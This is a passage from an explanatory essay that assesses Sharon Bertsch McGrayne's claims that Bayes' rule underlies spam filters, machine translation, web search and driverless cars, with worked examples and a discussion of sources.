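# Sharon Bertsch McGrayne on Bayesian methods in machine learning and artificial intelligence

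## McGrayne's history of Bayes' rule and her claims about computing

Sharon Bertsch McGrayne is a science writer best known for *The Theory That Would Not Die*, a 2011 history of Bayes' rule for general readers. Bayes' rule is a formula from probability theory that turns the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and so shows how much new evidence should change a belief. McGrayne credits the rule with many computer technologies, including spam filters, web search, machine translation and driverless cars. How far she is right depends a good deal on what "Bayesian" means when applied to a machine, because statisticians and computer scientists use the word in more than one sense.

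McGrayne was a newspaper reporter who turned to writing books when the industry ran into trouble. In ISHI's *Bayes' Rule*, an interview for a conference on DNA identification, she said that she begins every talk by telling the audience, "I'm not a statistician, a scientist, or a mathematician." Her book *Nobel Prize Women in Science* profiles 15 women who won the prize or contributed to work that won it for someone else. *A Lab of One's Own*, which she later wrote with the microbiologist Rita Colwell, began as a book about Bayes' rule in biology and became one about discrimination against women in science.

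*The Theory That Would Not Die* takes 320 pages to tell how Bayes' rule was discovered, became taboo and was revived. McGrayne (2015), in *The theory that never died*, retells the story in a few pages for *Mètode*, a journal of the University of Valencia. Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman and amateur mathematician, worked out the idea in the 1740s and left it in a notebook. His friend Richard Price published it after his death. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found it independently in 1774 and developed it into the form used today. The rule became taboo because of the frequentists, statisticians who judge the probability of an event by how often it has occurred and who thought a starting guess had no place in science. McGrayne casts one of them, Ronald Fisher, as the villain. People who had to decide quickly with little evidence kept using the rule, often in secret. They included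 artillery officers, insurers, Alan Turing's codebreakers and the US Navy, which used it to track Soviet submarines. Britain classified Turing's work, so the wartime successes didn't improve the rule's reputation, and McGrayne estimates that perhaps a hundred believers kept it going through the Cold War. The revival followed in the 1990s. The two chapters of the book's last part, "Victory", are "Eureka!" and "Rosetta Stones", and they extend the history to computing.

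### The rule, worked through

For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule reads:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The upright bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. The denominator P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, counting both the cases where H is true and those where it is false.

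An appendix to *The Theory That Would Not Die* applies Bayes' rule to mammograms. Of 10,000 women, 40 have breast cancer, and 32 of those 40 test positive. The prior is 40/10,000, or 0.4%, and the likelihood is 32/40, or 80%. (Early printings had 32/10,000 instead of 32/40, an error McGrayne corrects on her page for the book.) If we take 10% as a round figure for the share of healthy women who also test positive, then 996 of the 9,960 healthy women get a false alarm. In all, 1,028 women test positive, so the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer is 32/1,028, or about 3%. Most people guess far higher because they hear "80%" and forget how rare the disease is.

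A second test shows the updating that McGrayne stresses. In the ISHI interview she says one has to "multiply it over and over again" as each new fact appears. The 3% posterior from the first test becomes the new prior. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 26 of the 32 women with cancer test positive again, as do about 100 of the 996 healthy women, and the posterior rises to about 20%. But if some harmless feature of a woman's tissue caused a false positive on the first test, it may well cause another on the second, and then the multiplication overstates the evidence.

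A frequentist would accept the mammogram example because its prior is a count of women, not a measure of belief. The biostatistician Zeger (2012) points out in *The Theory That Would Not Die*, his review of the book for *Physics Today*, that Bayes' rule follows directly from the definition of conditional probability and that nobody disputes it. Frequentists object to using probability to measure belief. They hold that nature's facts are fixed and only the measurements vary, so it makes no sense to give a fact a probability.

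McGrayne's "Exhibit A" of the power of Bayes in the *Mètode* article is Air France Flight 447, which disappeared into the South Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. The crash was a single event, so there was no frequency to use as a prior, and searchers had to assign probabilities to areas of the sea floor using whatever they knew. Suppose they give one area 60% and another 40%, then search the first with equipment that would find wreckage there 80% of the time, and find nothing. The first area keeps 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the second keeps its 0.40. After rescaling, the first has a 23% probability and the second 77%, so the ships should move to the second area. McGrayne writes that Bayesian search theory ended a fruitless two-year hunt for the wreckage after a week of undersea searching.

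### What she claims for the rule

McGrayne set out her case about machines in *Why Bayes Rules*, published in Scientific American in May 2011, the month the book came out. She called the rule "the cornerstone of some of the most sophisticated robotics projects", citing Google's experimental cars, and added that Bayesian math "helps sort spam from e-mail", assess medical and security risks and decode DNA. She also summarized the rule in a line she has used ever since: "Initial Beliefs + Recent Objective Data = A New and Improved Belief." It is a good slogan, but the plus sign is slightly misleading because it stands for multiplication followed by rescaling.

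Four years later, McGrayne gave a longer list in *Mètode*. She wrote that "thanks to Bayes" we can filter spam, assess risks, search the internet for the pages we want and learn what we might like to buy. She said the military uses it to sharpen drone images and doctors use it to clarify MRI and PET scans. She also named Wall Street, astronomy, physics, genetics and machine translation, and added that "the list goes on and on". A blurb on her Authors Guild profile reads, "Use Google or Microsoft? Then you use Bayes' rule", and the abstract of her Microsoft Research talk, *Bayes' Rule*, says the rule "pervades modern life".

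Most of these are modest claims that engineers use the rule. A program can use Bayes' rule and owe most of its success to something else. "Cornerstone" and "thanks to" are stronger claims, because they make the rule the reason something works. Some readers have gone further. The Independent's admiring review, *The Theory That Would Not Die, By Sharon Bertsch*, says she shows how the rule "created a driverless car", which is more than she says in either article.

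McGrayne also presented her history in person to technology and AI audiences. Her *Talks and Articles* lists talks at Google's offices in California and New York in July 2011 and at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the future of technology, in New York on 16 October. *Singularity Summit*, the programme kept by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which co-organised the event, gives her title as "A History of Bayes' theorem". In *What You Missed at Singularity Summit 2011*, an audience member recalled the "food fights" among statisticians, the suspicion in the 1950s that the method was un-American, and the search for the Air France flight recorder. That account mentions no view of hers on the risks of AI, and she takes no position on them in the two articles or the ISHI interview.

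### Why the rule came back

McGrayne attributes the revival of Bayes' rule, and the end of the taboo against it, to practical changes rather than to an argument. In the ISHI interview she dates the change to the late 1990s and lists cheaper desktop computers, Markov chain Monte Carlo and free Bayesian software: "No one changed their philosophies on Bayes, but it just worked!" In the *Mètode* article she also credits newcomers: "Outsiders from computer science, physics and artificial intelligence poured into the field". They had not taken part in the old disputes, and she says they "depoliticized" and "secularized" the field.

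A Bayesian answer for a realistic model is an average over every possible setting of the model's unknown quantities, weighted by each setting's posterior probability. Usually nobody can calculate that average exactly. Markov chain Monte Carlo approximates it by sending a computer on a random walk among the settings, following rules that make it visit each one in proportion to its posterior probability. The average over the visited settings then comes close to the exact one.

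UnHerd's *The reverend who predicted the future* (2018), an independent account, describes a change of similar size. It singles out Gibbs sampling, a form of the method that redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. Before Gibbs sampling, applying the theorem was "practically impossible", and afterwards it was "(almost) trivial". McGrayne is less consistent about dates than about causes. Her website's summary of the book puts the decisive arrival of off-the-shelf computing in the 1980s, *Mètode* puts it in the 1990s, and the interview puts it in the late 1990s. The ingredients need not all have arrived together, but her phrase in *Mètode*, "almost overnight", shortens the process for the sake of the story.

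If Bayes' rule won because it worked, it keeps its place in computing only as long as it works better than the alternatives. McGrayne seems to accept this. She told ISHI, "Nowadays, you pick and choose the method that's best for the problem." That is much more measured than her book's subtitle, in which Bayes' rule "emerged triumphant from two centuries of controversy".

### What "Bayesian" can mean

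The main alternative to Bayesian methods in much of computing is maximum likelihood, which uses no prior and chooses the single set of parameter values that makes the observed data most probable. For example, if a coin's probability of heads is p, the probability of getting three heads in three tosses is p × p × p, which is largest when p = 1. After only three tosses, all heads, maximum likelihood therefore estimates the probability of heads as 1 and of tails as 0.

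A Bayesian starts with a prior over all the values p might take. A common choice is Beta(2,2), a curve proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at one half and falls to zero at both ends. It expresses the belief that the coin is probably roughly fair and can certainly land either way. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to p⁴(1 − p), or Beta(5,2), whose mean is 5/7, about 0.71. Adding two imaginary heads and two imaginary tails to the real tally gives the same result, five heads in seven tosses. With 300 heads in 300 tosses, the same prior gives 302/304, or 0.993, and hardly matters. Zeger points out that the two approaches tend to agree once there is enough evidence.

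With the coin and the mammogram in hand, it is possible to separate three things that people mean by a Bayesian system.

- **The system uses Bayes' rule as a step in a calculation.** The mammogram sum does this. It takes its rates as given, and they can come from anywhere. The figure of 32/40 is itself a maximum-likelihood estimate, the plain proportion observed, so one can apply Bayes' rule all day with numbers that Fisher would have approved.
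- **The system performs full Bayesian inference.** It keeps a probability distribution over all settings of its parameters and averages its predictions over that distribution. For the coin, this means keeping the whole Beta(5,2) curve. The curve carries information that its mean does not: averaged over it, the chance that the next two tosses are both heads is 15/28, about 0.54, whereas squaring 5/7 gives 0.51. In a model with millions of parameters, averaging of this sort is very expensive.
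- **The system's answers come close to the Bayesian ones, however it reaches them.** A gambler who looks at three heads and says "about 70%" has done no calculation and is nearly right by the standard of that prior. Here Bayes' rule is a yardstick for behaviour, and researchers hold it up to brains and to neural networks as well as to gamblers.

A system can be Bayesian in one of these ways and not in the others, and its inventor's opinions don't determine whether it is Bayesian. For example, Rudolf Kalman's filter for tracking moving objects has a Bayesian interpretation. An online reviewer of McGrayne's book, in *Book Review*, was most surprised to learn from it that Kalman did not derive the filter from Bayes' rule and disliked Bayesian methods.

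### How readers received the book

McGrayne told ISHI that before the book came out, several statisticians refused to help her and one shouted over the phone, "This is awful! This is stupid! This is dangerous!" The published reviews were mostly warm. Her website quotes Robert Kass, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the book "an example of the best in historical scientific journalism". Zeger found her well informed, with "a dramatic eye", and thought her account of Laplace was superb.

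The complaints concern what the book leaves out. The introduction to *Sharon Bertsch McGrayne Answers Questions*, an interview in the American Statistical Association's magazine *CHANCE*, praised the story for being "told without formulas". That is nearly true, though her list of corrections fixes a formula on page 131. The *Editor's Letter* in the same issue praised the book but judged that it "runs out of steam" on recent developments, while acknowledging that the newer Monte Carlo methods are hard to explain to lay readers. This is a real gap for anyone interested in computing, because her account of the revival depends on those developments.

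Hayden (2012), in *The Theory that Would Not Die*, a review for the Mathematical Association of America, is more critical. He recommends the book and calls McGrayne a gifted storyteller, but complains that she often does not make clear whether "Bayes" means the theorem or one of the disputes around it, so the reader cannot tell which mattered in a given application. He compares the book to a biographical play whose subject "never comes on stage". He adds that the worked example in the appendix gives little clue to why the theorem was controversial, and he is right because, as already noted, the example's prior is a head count.

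One of her own stories supports his point. In 1999 a court convicted Sally Clark, an English lawyer, of murder after two of her babies had died. A paediatrician had put the odds of two natural deaths at one in 73 million by treating the deaths as independent. McGrayne told ISHI that Bayes would have brought out the fact that some families are prone to cot death. But Bayes' rule does not determine whether two deaths are independent. Independence is an assumption about the likelihood, and a frequentist could also have questioned it. The rule would have added a comparison with how rare it is for a mother to murder two of her babies.

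Readers have made similar objections to the example of Nate Silver, the election forecaster who called 49 of the 50 states correctly in 2008. One replied that Silver's method was an intelligently weighted average of polls, with nothing particularly Bayesian about it. McGrayne notes in *Mètode* that "Bayes" has become "political shorthand" in Washington for making decisions based on data. If the word is used that loosely, almost any program that learns from data would count as Bayesian, and readers would learn very little about how a program works from being told that it is Bayesian.

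## Spam filters, web search and machine translation

McGrayne's claim about spam filters is easier to check than most of her claims about computing, because it includes a company and a date. In *The theory that never died*, she presents spam filters as "Exhibit C" of the power of Bayes. She remembers starting work each morning by clearing out Viagra ads, and writes that this changed when "a patent for Bayesian spam filters was issued to Microsoft in 2000".

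### The Microsoft patent

The patent exists and the date is right. Five researchers applied for it on 23 June 1998, and the US patent office granted it to Microsoft on 12 December 2000. "Bayesian" describes it less accurately, because Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues (2000), in *Technique which utilizes a probabilistic classifier to detect "junk" e-mail*, claim any "probabilistic classifier" that estimates how likely a message is to be junk and retrains itself when the user corrects it. A later claim lists six ways to build one, three of which have "Bayesian" in their names. The others are a decision tree, content matching and a support vector machine.

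In the patent's description, Horvitz and colleagues prefer the support vector machine, which does not use Bayes' rule. It gives every word a weight and sets the weights to leave the widest gap between junk and good mail in its training examples. An S-shaped curve then turns a message's total into a probability. The inventors were not the first to use the Bayesian version either. Paul Graham, a programmer who wrote his own filter, points out in *Microsoft Patent* that a Bayesian mail sorter called ifile predates the application by two years, and a paper by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin on Bayesian spam filtering by three months.

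It is even harder to date the relief to 2000. That year Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues wrote that most filters still relied on handwritten keyword patterns. Microsoft (2003) announced in November 2003 that it was adding SmartScreen, a filter from its research laboratory, to all its email products. At the time, spam probably made up more than half of all email. Heckerman, one of the inventors, wrote in 2007 with Joshua Goodman and Gordon Cormack that spam had grown from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80%, but that only a small fraction of it now reached users. The improvement McGrayne remembers therefore probably reached most people some years after the patent.

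### How naive Bayes sorts mail

The simplest method on the patent's list, and the one that made "Bayesian" a familiar word in spam filtering, is naive Bayes. It applies Bayes' rule as if the words in a message were independent of one another within spam and within good mail. The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

posterior odds of spam = prior odds × P(word 1 | spam)/P(word 1 | good) × P(word 2 | spam)/P(word 2 | good) × …

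Suppose 60% of a user's mail is spam, so the prior odds of spam are 1.5 to 1. A message arrives containing "unsubscribe", which is 50 times as likely to appear in spam as in good mail, and "tonight", which is 8 times as likely to appear in good mail as in spam. The posterior odds of spam are 1.5 × 50 ÷ 8, or about 9.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 90%.

Suppose the message also contains "opt-in", which appears in exactly the same messages as "unsubscribe" in this user's mail. The extra word adds no information, so the right answer is still 90%. But naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 50 again and gets 469 to 1, or 99.8%.

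The filter still correctly puts the message in the spam folder, because both figures are well over one half. A filter can estimate probabilities badly and still sort messages well. The error matters more when the filter requires near-certainty to classify a message as spam. A third word of the same kind would raise the filter's estimate to 99.996%, above a threshold of 99.9%, although the true figure is only 90%.

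### The 1998 experiment

Four of the patent's five inventors tested naive Bayes on real mail in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998). They collected 1,789 messages, 1,578 of them junk, then trained the filter on the earliest 1,538 and tested it on the remaining 251. The filter reduced each message to the 500 yes-or-no features that best separated junk from good mail in the training set. It classified a message as junk only if the estimated probability of junk was above 99.9%, which is equivalent to treating misclassifying a good message as 999 times worse than letting a junk message through.

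Using words alone, the filter had a precision of 97.1% (the share of messages it marked as junk that were junk) and a recall of 94.3% (the share of all junk that it caught). Adding about 35 telltale phrases, such as "FREE!" and "be over 21", barely helped. Adding about 20 features unrelated to wording raised precision to 100% and recall to 98.3%. These included whether the sender's address ended in .edu, whether the message had an attachment and whether it arrived at night. The researchers came up with most of these features in a short brainstorming meeting. Bayes' rule gave them a convenient way to combine such clues, but much of the improvement came from knowing what junk mail looks like.

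The collection was nearly 90% junk and its good messages were ones that users had chosen to keep, so it wasn't much like an ordinary inbox. Sahami and colleagues therefore also trained a filter on a year of one user's mail and tested it on the following week's 222 messages. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged three good ones. One was spam that somebody had forwarded with the words "Check out this spam...", and the other two were unimportant news stories. The researchers concluded that such a filter was practical for commercial use. The result was promising, but one user's week is a small test. They also doubted that naive Bayes gave very accurate probabilities, because of its independence assumption, and suggested support vector machines for further work.

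### Graham's essay

The method spread among programmers after Graham (2002) described, in *A Plan for Spam*, a filter he had written for his own mail. He counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones, and gave each word a spam probability. For a new message, the filter combined the 15 words whose probabilities were furthest from 50%, and treated the message as spam if the result was above 90%. He chose several details by trial and error, such as counting every occurrence in good mail twice to make the filter less likely to throw good messages away. The filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and, at that point, had flagged no good mail.

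Graham thought the great advantage of the Bayesian approach was that it produced a real probability instead of a score that nobody could interpret, but his own example weakens that argument. In his mail, "sex" indicated a 97% probability of spam and "sexy" 99%, and he wrote that by Bayes' rule a message containing both had a 99.97% chance of being spam. That figure is right only if the two words occur independently of each other, both in spam and in legitimate mail, which is unlikely.

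Readers told Graham about the 1998 work, and in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) he asked "why wasn't everyone using it?" He concluded that the early filters hadn't been good enough. The better of the two he knew of, Pantel and Lin's, caught 92% of spam and wrongly flagged 1.16% of good mail. Graham's own count of false alarms had by then risen to five in about 7,740 good messages. He thought his filter did better partly because it had a larger training set and used message headers, which Pantel and Lin had ignored. All his figures come from one programmer's mail, in which a word like "Lisp", the name of a programming language, almost guaranteed that a message was not spam.

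A note to the same essay calls the method "a degenerate case of Bayes' Rule". Besides assuming independence, Graham set the prior at fifty-fifty, because the share of spam in his mail changed too much from hour to hour to be useful. In the example above, a fifty-fifty prior would lower the answer from 90% to 86%. So the filter that did most to popularise "Bayesian" spam filtering made almost no use of the "Initial Beliefs" that begin McGrayne's slogan.

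### What replaced naive Bayes

Within a few years, researchers were getting better results without Bayes' rule. In *Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training*, Goodman and Yih (2006) explain the difference between generative and discriminative models by comparing birds with mammals. A generative model, such as naive Bayes, contains a full description of each group, enough to draw new examples of either. A discriminative model concentrates on what separates them, such as feathers and hair. Their discriminative filter uses logistic regression. It starts every word's weight at zero, adds up the weights of the words in each message and converts the total into a probability of spam. Once given the correct answer, it raises or lowers those weights, with larger changes for larger errors.

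Logistic regression avoids counting the same evidence twice when two words always appear together. "Unsubscribe" and "opt-in" would get the same adjustments, so each would end up multiplying the odds by about 7 instead of 50, and together they would multiply them by the correct 50.

In the first results, on a collection of Enron's email, the filter missed 1.72% of spam with a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 good messages, against 1.78% for the best entrant in an earlier competition. On a second collection it missed 6.6%, against 3.9% for an existing filter called bogofilter. By 2007, Heckerman and his co-authors reported that logistic regression and support vector machines could halve the spam that got past naive Bayes. Microsoft's Hotmail was by then asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label messages, to keep up with spammers who changed their wording as soon as a filter learned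 it.

Large mail services now use neural networks alongside other checks, such as the reputation of the sender. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* describes RETVec, which prepares text for a neural network and improved Gmail's spam detection by 38%. Google's December 2024 post *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that the company blocked 20% more spam than before by using a large language model it had trained on phishing, malware and spam.

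McGrayne is therefore right that early spam filters used Bayes' rule. They were Bayesian in the plainest of the term's three meanings, because the rule was a step in their calculation. They did not perform full Bayesian inference, since they used a single estimate for each word's probability. When words tended to occur together, the filters' calculated probabilities were not close to the correct posterior, even if the filters sorted the message correctly.

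### Translation through a noisy channel

The title of McGrayne's last chapter, "Rosetta Stones", echoes a joke from the early days of statistical translation. Mitchell writes in *Whether Something Works* that the computational linguist Yorick Wilks mockingly called the records of the Canadian parliament "the Rosetta Stone, one might say, of modern MT" (machine translation). Parliament published its debates in both English and French, and a team at IBM used them to build a translation system that needed almost no knowledge of grammar.

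The team presented its method in 1988 and published it in 1990. The method treated a French sentence as an English sentence garbled by a noisy channel, such as a bad telephone line. The idea goes back to Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, who suggested in a 1949 memorandum that translation might resemble code-breaking. According to Schwartz's *The History and Promise of Machine Translation*, the memorandum foreshadowed the noisy-channel model.

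To translate a French sentence f, the system looks for the English sentence e with the highest posterior probability. By Bayes' rule:

P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) / P(f)

P(f) is the same for every candidate, so the system can ignore it and choose the English sentence e that makes P(e) × P(f | e) largest. P(e) is the language model, which measures how likely e is as English. P(f | e) is the translation model, which measures how likely the French sentence f is, given e.

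The French sentence *le chat noir dort* can serve as an example, with made-up probabilities. A crude translation model may give a higher P(f | e) to "the cat black sleeps" (0.02) than to "the black cat sleeps" (0.01), because the first follows the French word for word. But phrases like "the cat black" are very rare in the language model's training text, so it gives the first candidate a probability of one in a billion and the second one in a million. Multiplying the two probabilities for each candidate gives "the black cat sleeps" a score 500 times higher. A fluent mistranslation such as "the black dog sleeps" would get a low score from the translation model, because *chat* is a very unlikely rendering of "dog".

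The split is useful because each model can make up for gaps in the other. The translation model doesn't have to capture where adjectives go in English, because the language model can learn that from any English text, which is far more plentiful than English text paired with a French translation.

The prior here is over sentences and comes from counting English text. IBM's team had no prior over the model's parameters, which they fitted by maximum likelihood. The parliamentary records showed which sentences matched but not which words, so the program began by treating every French word as an equally probable translation of, say, "starred". These equal probabilities were only a starting point for the search, not a prior. The program used them to estimate which words matched, recounted the words accordingly and repeated the process, making the training data more probable each time. Eventually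 it connected "starred" with *marquées de un astérisque*.

### Did Bayes win the argument?

McGrayne lists machine translation among the uses of Bayes's theorem, and Stix (2006) also wrote in *Scientific American* that IBM's system, Candide, derived its probabilities from the theorem. But the dispute that statistical translation won was not the one in her book. Mitchell describes a 1992 conference in Montreal at which "rationalists", who wrote linguistic rules, met "empiricists", who learned from data. Robert Mercer of IBM said that empiricists cared about "whether something works or not", which resembles McGrayne's explanation of the Bayesian revival. His opponents were not frequentists, though, and a frequentist could have joined IBM's side, since its probabilities came from counting.

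Translation researchers soon loosened the connection with Bayes' rule. In 2002 Franz Och and Hermann Ney, then at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, proposed scoring P(e | f) directly. Their system gave each candidate a weighted sum:

score(e) = λ₁ log P(e) + λ₂ log P(f | e) + λ₃ × (any other useful feature) + …

If the first two weights are 1 and there are no other terms, the highest-scoring candidate is the one IBM's formula would choose. Och and Ney chose the weights that made good translations score well, and added features, such as sentence length, that are not part of Bayes' rule. They also found that replacing P(f | e) with P(e | f), the probability in the other direction, gave translations of about the same quality. This makes no sense as an application of Bayes' rule, because it counts the prior twice. The move from IBM's formula to Och and Ney's method is the same as the move from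 naive Bayes to logistic regression.

All this happened nine years before McGrayne's book. Google hired Och in 2004, and he led its translation work. In Xconomy's *Inside Google’s Age of Augmented Humanity*, published in January 2011, he credited scale: "The magic comes from these massive amounts of data." His earlier university system had needed a few days to translate one sentence, and Google had the computers to translate quickly.

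In 2016 Google began replacing statistical translation with neural networks. A neural translator reads the French sentence and assigns a probability to every possible next English word, given the English it has already produced. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in the translation gives P(e | f) for the whole sentence, without a separate prior or Bayes' rule to reverse the direction. Large language models, which lead translation evaluations in 2025 and 2026, also translate word by word. They learn mostly from ordinary text, so they keep one great advantage of IBM's split, the use of untranslated text, without needing the split.

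IBM's system, like the early spam filters, was Bayesian only in the limited sense that it used Bayes' rule as a step, with parameters estimated by maximum likelihood. By 2011 the leading systems still used IBM's components but no longer combined them according to the rule, and neural translators don't use the rule as a step.

### Web search

McGrayne's claim about web search is the hardest to assess, because in the *Mètode* article she doesn't say which part of a search engine she means. Spelling correction is the clearest case in her favour. It uses the noisy-channel model again, with the typist as the channel. If someone types "teh", the program looks for the word w that makes P(w) × P("teh" | w) largest. The typist may have swapped two letters of "the" or left a letter out of "tech". If those slips are about equally common, the program chooses "the", because people write it much more often.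 Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, published a short program in 2007 that works this way.

Some methods of matching pages to a query also derive from Bayes' rule. In the 1970s Stephen Robertson and Karen Spärck Jones used the rule to rank documents by their odds of being relevant, with an independence assumption much like that of naive Bayes. Search engines long used formulas based on their work.

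PageRank, the method that first set Google apart, does not use Bayes' rule. It ranks a page highly if many pages link to it, especially pages that themselves rank highly. A page's rank is the share of time a person would spend there if they clicked on links at random and now and then jumped to a random page. The calculation involves probability and a random walk, as Markov chain Monte Carlo does, but it does not update a prior with evidence. Google still uses links, together with many other signals and with neural networks that compare the meaning of a query with the text of a page. One of these networks, BERT, has been part of its search engine since 2019.

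The blurb on McGrayne's Authors Guild profile, "Use Google or Microsoft? Then you use Bayes' rule", is therefore fair for anyone whose spelling such a program has corrected, again in the sense that the rule is a step in the calculation. Her statement that we can find the web pages we want "thanks to Bayes" overstates the rule's role, since the method that made Google's results stand out was not Bayesian in any of the three senses.

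## Driverless cars and the Bayesian brain

McGrayne's boldest claim about a machine concerns driverless cars. In her 2011 Scientific American article, she wrote that the ability of Google's cars to analyse data from cameras, radar and lasers "lies in the 18th-century math theorem known as Bayes' rule". She also reported that Sebastian Thrun, who directed both Google's driverless car project and Stanford University's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said Bayes was revolutionising robotics.

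In *The theory that never died*, McGrayne explains that the car starts with detailed maps, and its sensors gather new data to update them and calculate "what is probably the safest way to drive at that particular moment". This description treats two tasks as one, since the car must work out where it is and what surrounds it, and then decide what to do. Bayes' rule is well suited to the first task, because every sensor makes errors and the car has to combine what it expects with what it measures. Animals have the same problem with their eyes and limbs, and the same arithmetic applies to them.

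### Predict, then correct

The usual tool for the first job is the Bayes filter. It keeps a probability distribution over something that changes, such as a car's position, and repeats two steps:

- **Predict.** P(position now | earlier readings) = the sum, over every possible earlier position, of P(position now | earlier position) × P(earlier position | earlier readings)
- **Correct.** P(position now | all readings) ∝ P(new reading | position now) × P(position now | earlier readings)

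The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first step moves the distribution along with the car and spreads it out, because wheels slip and speedometers are inexact. The second step is Bayes' rule, with the prediction as the prior. If all the distributions are bell curves and the motion is simple enough, the filter is a Kalman filter, which only has to store a mean and a variance (the square of the standard deviation).

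Suppose the filter predicts that a car is 10 m past a junction, with a variance of 4, and a sensor puts it at 12 m, with a variance of 1. The sensor is the more reliable of the two, so it gets the larger weight:

weight on the sensor = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6 m

new variance = (4 × 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8

The new variance is smaller than either of the old ones, so even the less precise source has improved the estimate. If the car now drives 5 m and the motion adds a variance of 3.2, the next prediction is 16.6 m with a variance of 4. In a tunnel, where no satellite readings arrive, the variance keeps growing, so the first reading after the tunnel gets a larger weight than usual.

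The prior changes the estimate here, unlike the fifty-fifty prior in Graham's spam filter. But one can reach the same estimate without Bayes' rule. If the two errors are independent, an average that gives the sensor weight w has a variance of w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 4, which is smallest when w is 0.8. A frequentist, or Kalman himself, could accept the filter on those grounds.

### Stanley

Thrun's team at Stanford built Stanley, a modified Volkswagen Touareg that won the 2005 Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. None of the 15 vehicles that raced in 2004 had covered more than 5% of the course. In 2005 five of the 23 starters finished, and Stanley was the fastest, at just under six hours and 54 minutes. The paper *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes the car's software in enough detail to show where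 it used Bayes' rule.

Stanley used Bayesian methods most clearly to estimate its position. A Kalman filter tracked 15 quantities, including position, velocity and orientation, and updated them 100 times a second from satellite positioning, inertial sensors and the turning of the wheels. Its prediction step normally allowed for the car sliding in any direction, because tyres slip on desert ground. When the satellite signal dropped out, the filter switched to the stricter assumption that the car moved only in the direction it was pointing. On a paved road, this kept the error to 1.7 m after 1.3 km without a signal. Simpler Kalman filters tracked the edges of the road so that Stanley could stay near the middle, where there are fewer rocks and posts.

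Detecting obstacles was harder. Five lasers on the roof scanned the ground ahead, and the software looked for nearby points that differed in height by more than 15 cm. But an error of half a degree in the car's estimated tilt shifts a point 30 m away by about 26 cm, enough to make flat road look like an obstacle. With this height test, the software classified 12.6% of drivable ground as blocked. Thrun and colleagues noticed that the false height differences were largest between points scanned at different times, because the tilt error had more time to drift. They replaced the test with a probabilistic one in which the expected error grew with the time between scans.

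They then tuned the test on labelled data. A person drove the car over clear ground, and the software labelled the strip under the wheels as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles. A learning program adjusted the height limit, the probability threshold and the assumed error sizes to separate the two kinds of ground as well as possible. On fresh data, the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as blocked fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. The share of the side strips marked as obstacles hardly changed, from 22.6% to 22.0%. (It was never going to be near 100%, because much of that ground was flat too.)

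That is a large improvement, but the figures combine the effects of the probabilistic test and the tuning, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The test has a careful model of measurement error but no prior for how common obstacles are, and its tuning is discriminative, like that of the spam filters that replaced naive Bayes, so it isn't Bayesian in the way the position filter is. The test also depended on accurate timing. During the race the laser data stalled 17 times, the software gave some scans the wrong times, and Stanley swerved around obstacles that weren't there.

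Another learned component may have decided the race. The lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 m ahead, which limited the car to 25 mph. The software learned the colours of the ground that the lasers had just found to be safe, then searched camera images for similar colours up to about 70 m away. Without the camera, Thrun and colleagues estimate, Stanley would have needed about seven hours and five minutes and might have lost to a rival from Carnegie Mellon University.

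Stanley's planner chose a path by comparing penalties rather than by applying Bayes' rule. It penalised possible paths for hitting obstacles, leaving the course and straying from the middle of the road, then picked the one with the lowest total. Stanley used a geometric formula to steer towards that path. McGrayne's account in *Mètode* is therefore right about updating but wrong to present the safest way to drive as its direct product. Thrun and colleagues attribute Stanley's robustness to "the pervasive use of machine learning" and extensive testing. Stanley could not drive in traffic, so Google's 2011 cars needed much more. The 2006 paper supports a claim that Bayesian estimation was one essential part of the system, but not that it accounted for the whole ability to analyse data.

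### What the cars rely on now

Google's project became the company Waymo, whose cars now carry passengers without a driver. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large neural network with three main parts. The first combines camera, lidar (laser scanning) and radar data for quick reactions. The second, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. The third uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. A smaller copy of this network runs in the car, and a separate system checks each path before the car follows it.

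In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe some of the methods behind such a system. They trained networks on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Given five seconds of recent movement, the road layout and the traffic lights, a network forecasts the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. It builds the forecast from a fixed list of small movements, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. Like a neural translator, the network learns a probability distribution over possible futures directly, by maximum likelihood and without Bayes' rule. Its performance improved steadily as the researchers used more computing power.

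Neural networks also rival the Kalman filter at one of its traditional tasks, tracking other vehicles. In *STT*, Jing, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared a learned tracker from Waymo with a Kalman filter. On the standard measure of detecting vehicles and telling them apart over time, the learned tracker scored 58.2 and the Kalman filter 56.5. The gap widened to 48.0 against 34.6 on a stricter measure that also required accurate speeds and accelerations. The learned tracker can learn from an object's appearance as well as its past positions, which a Kalman filter can't easily do.

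Other companies go further towards a single network that turns sensor data into driving:

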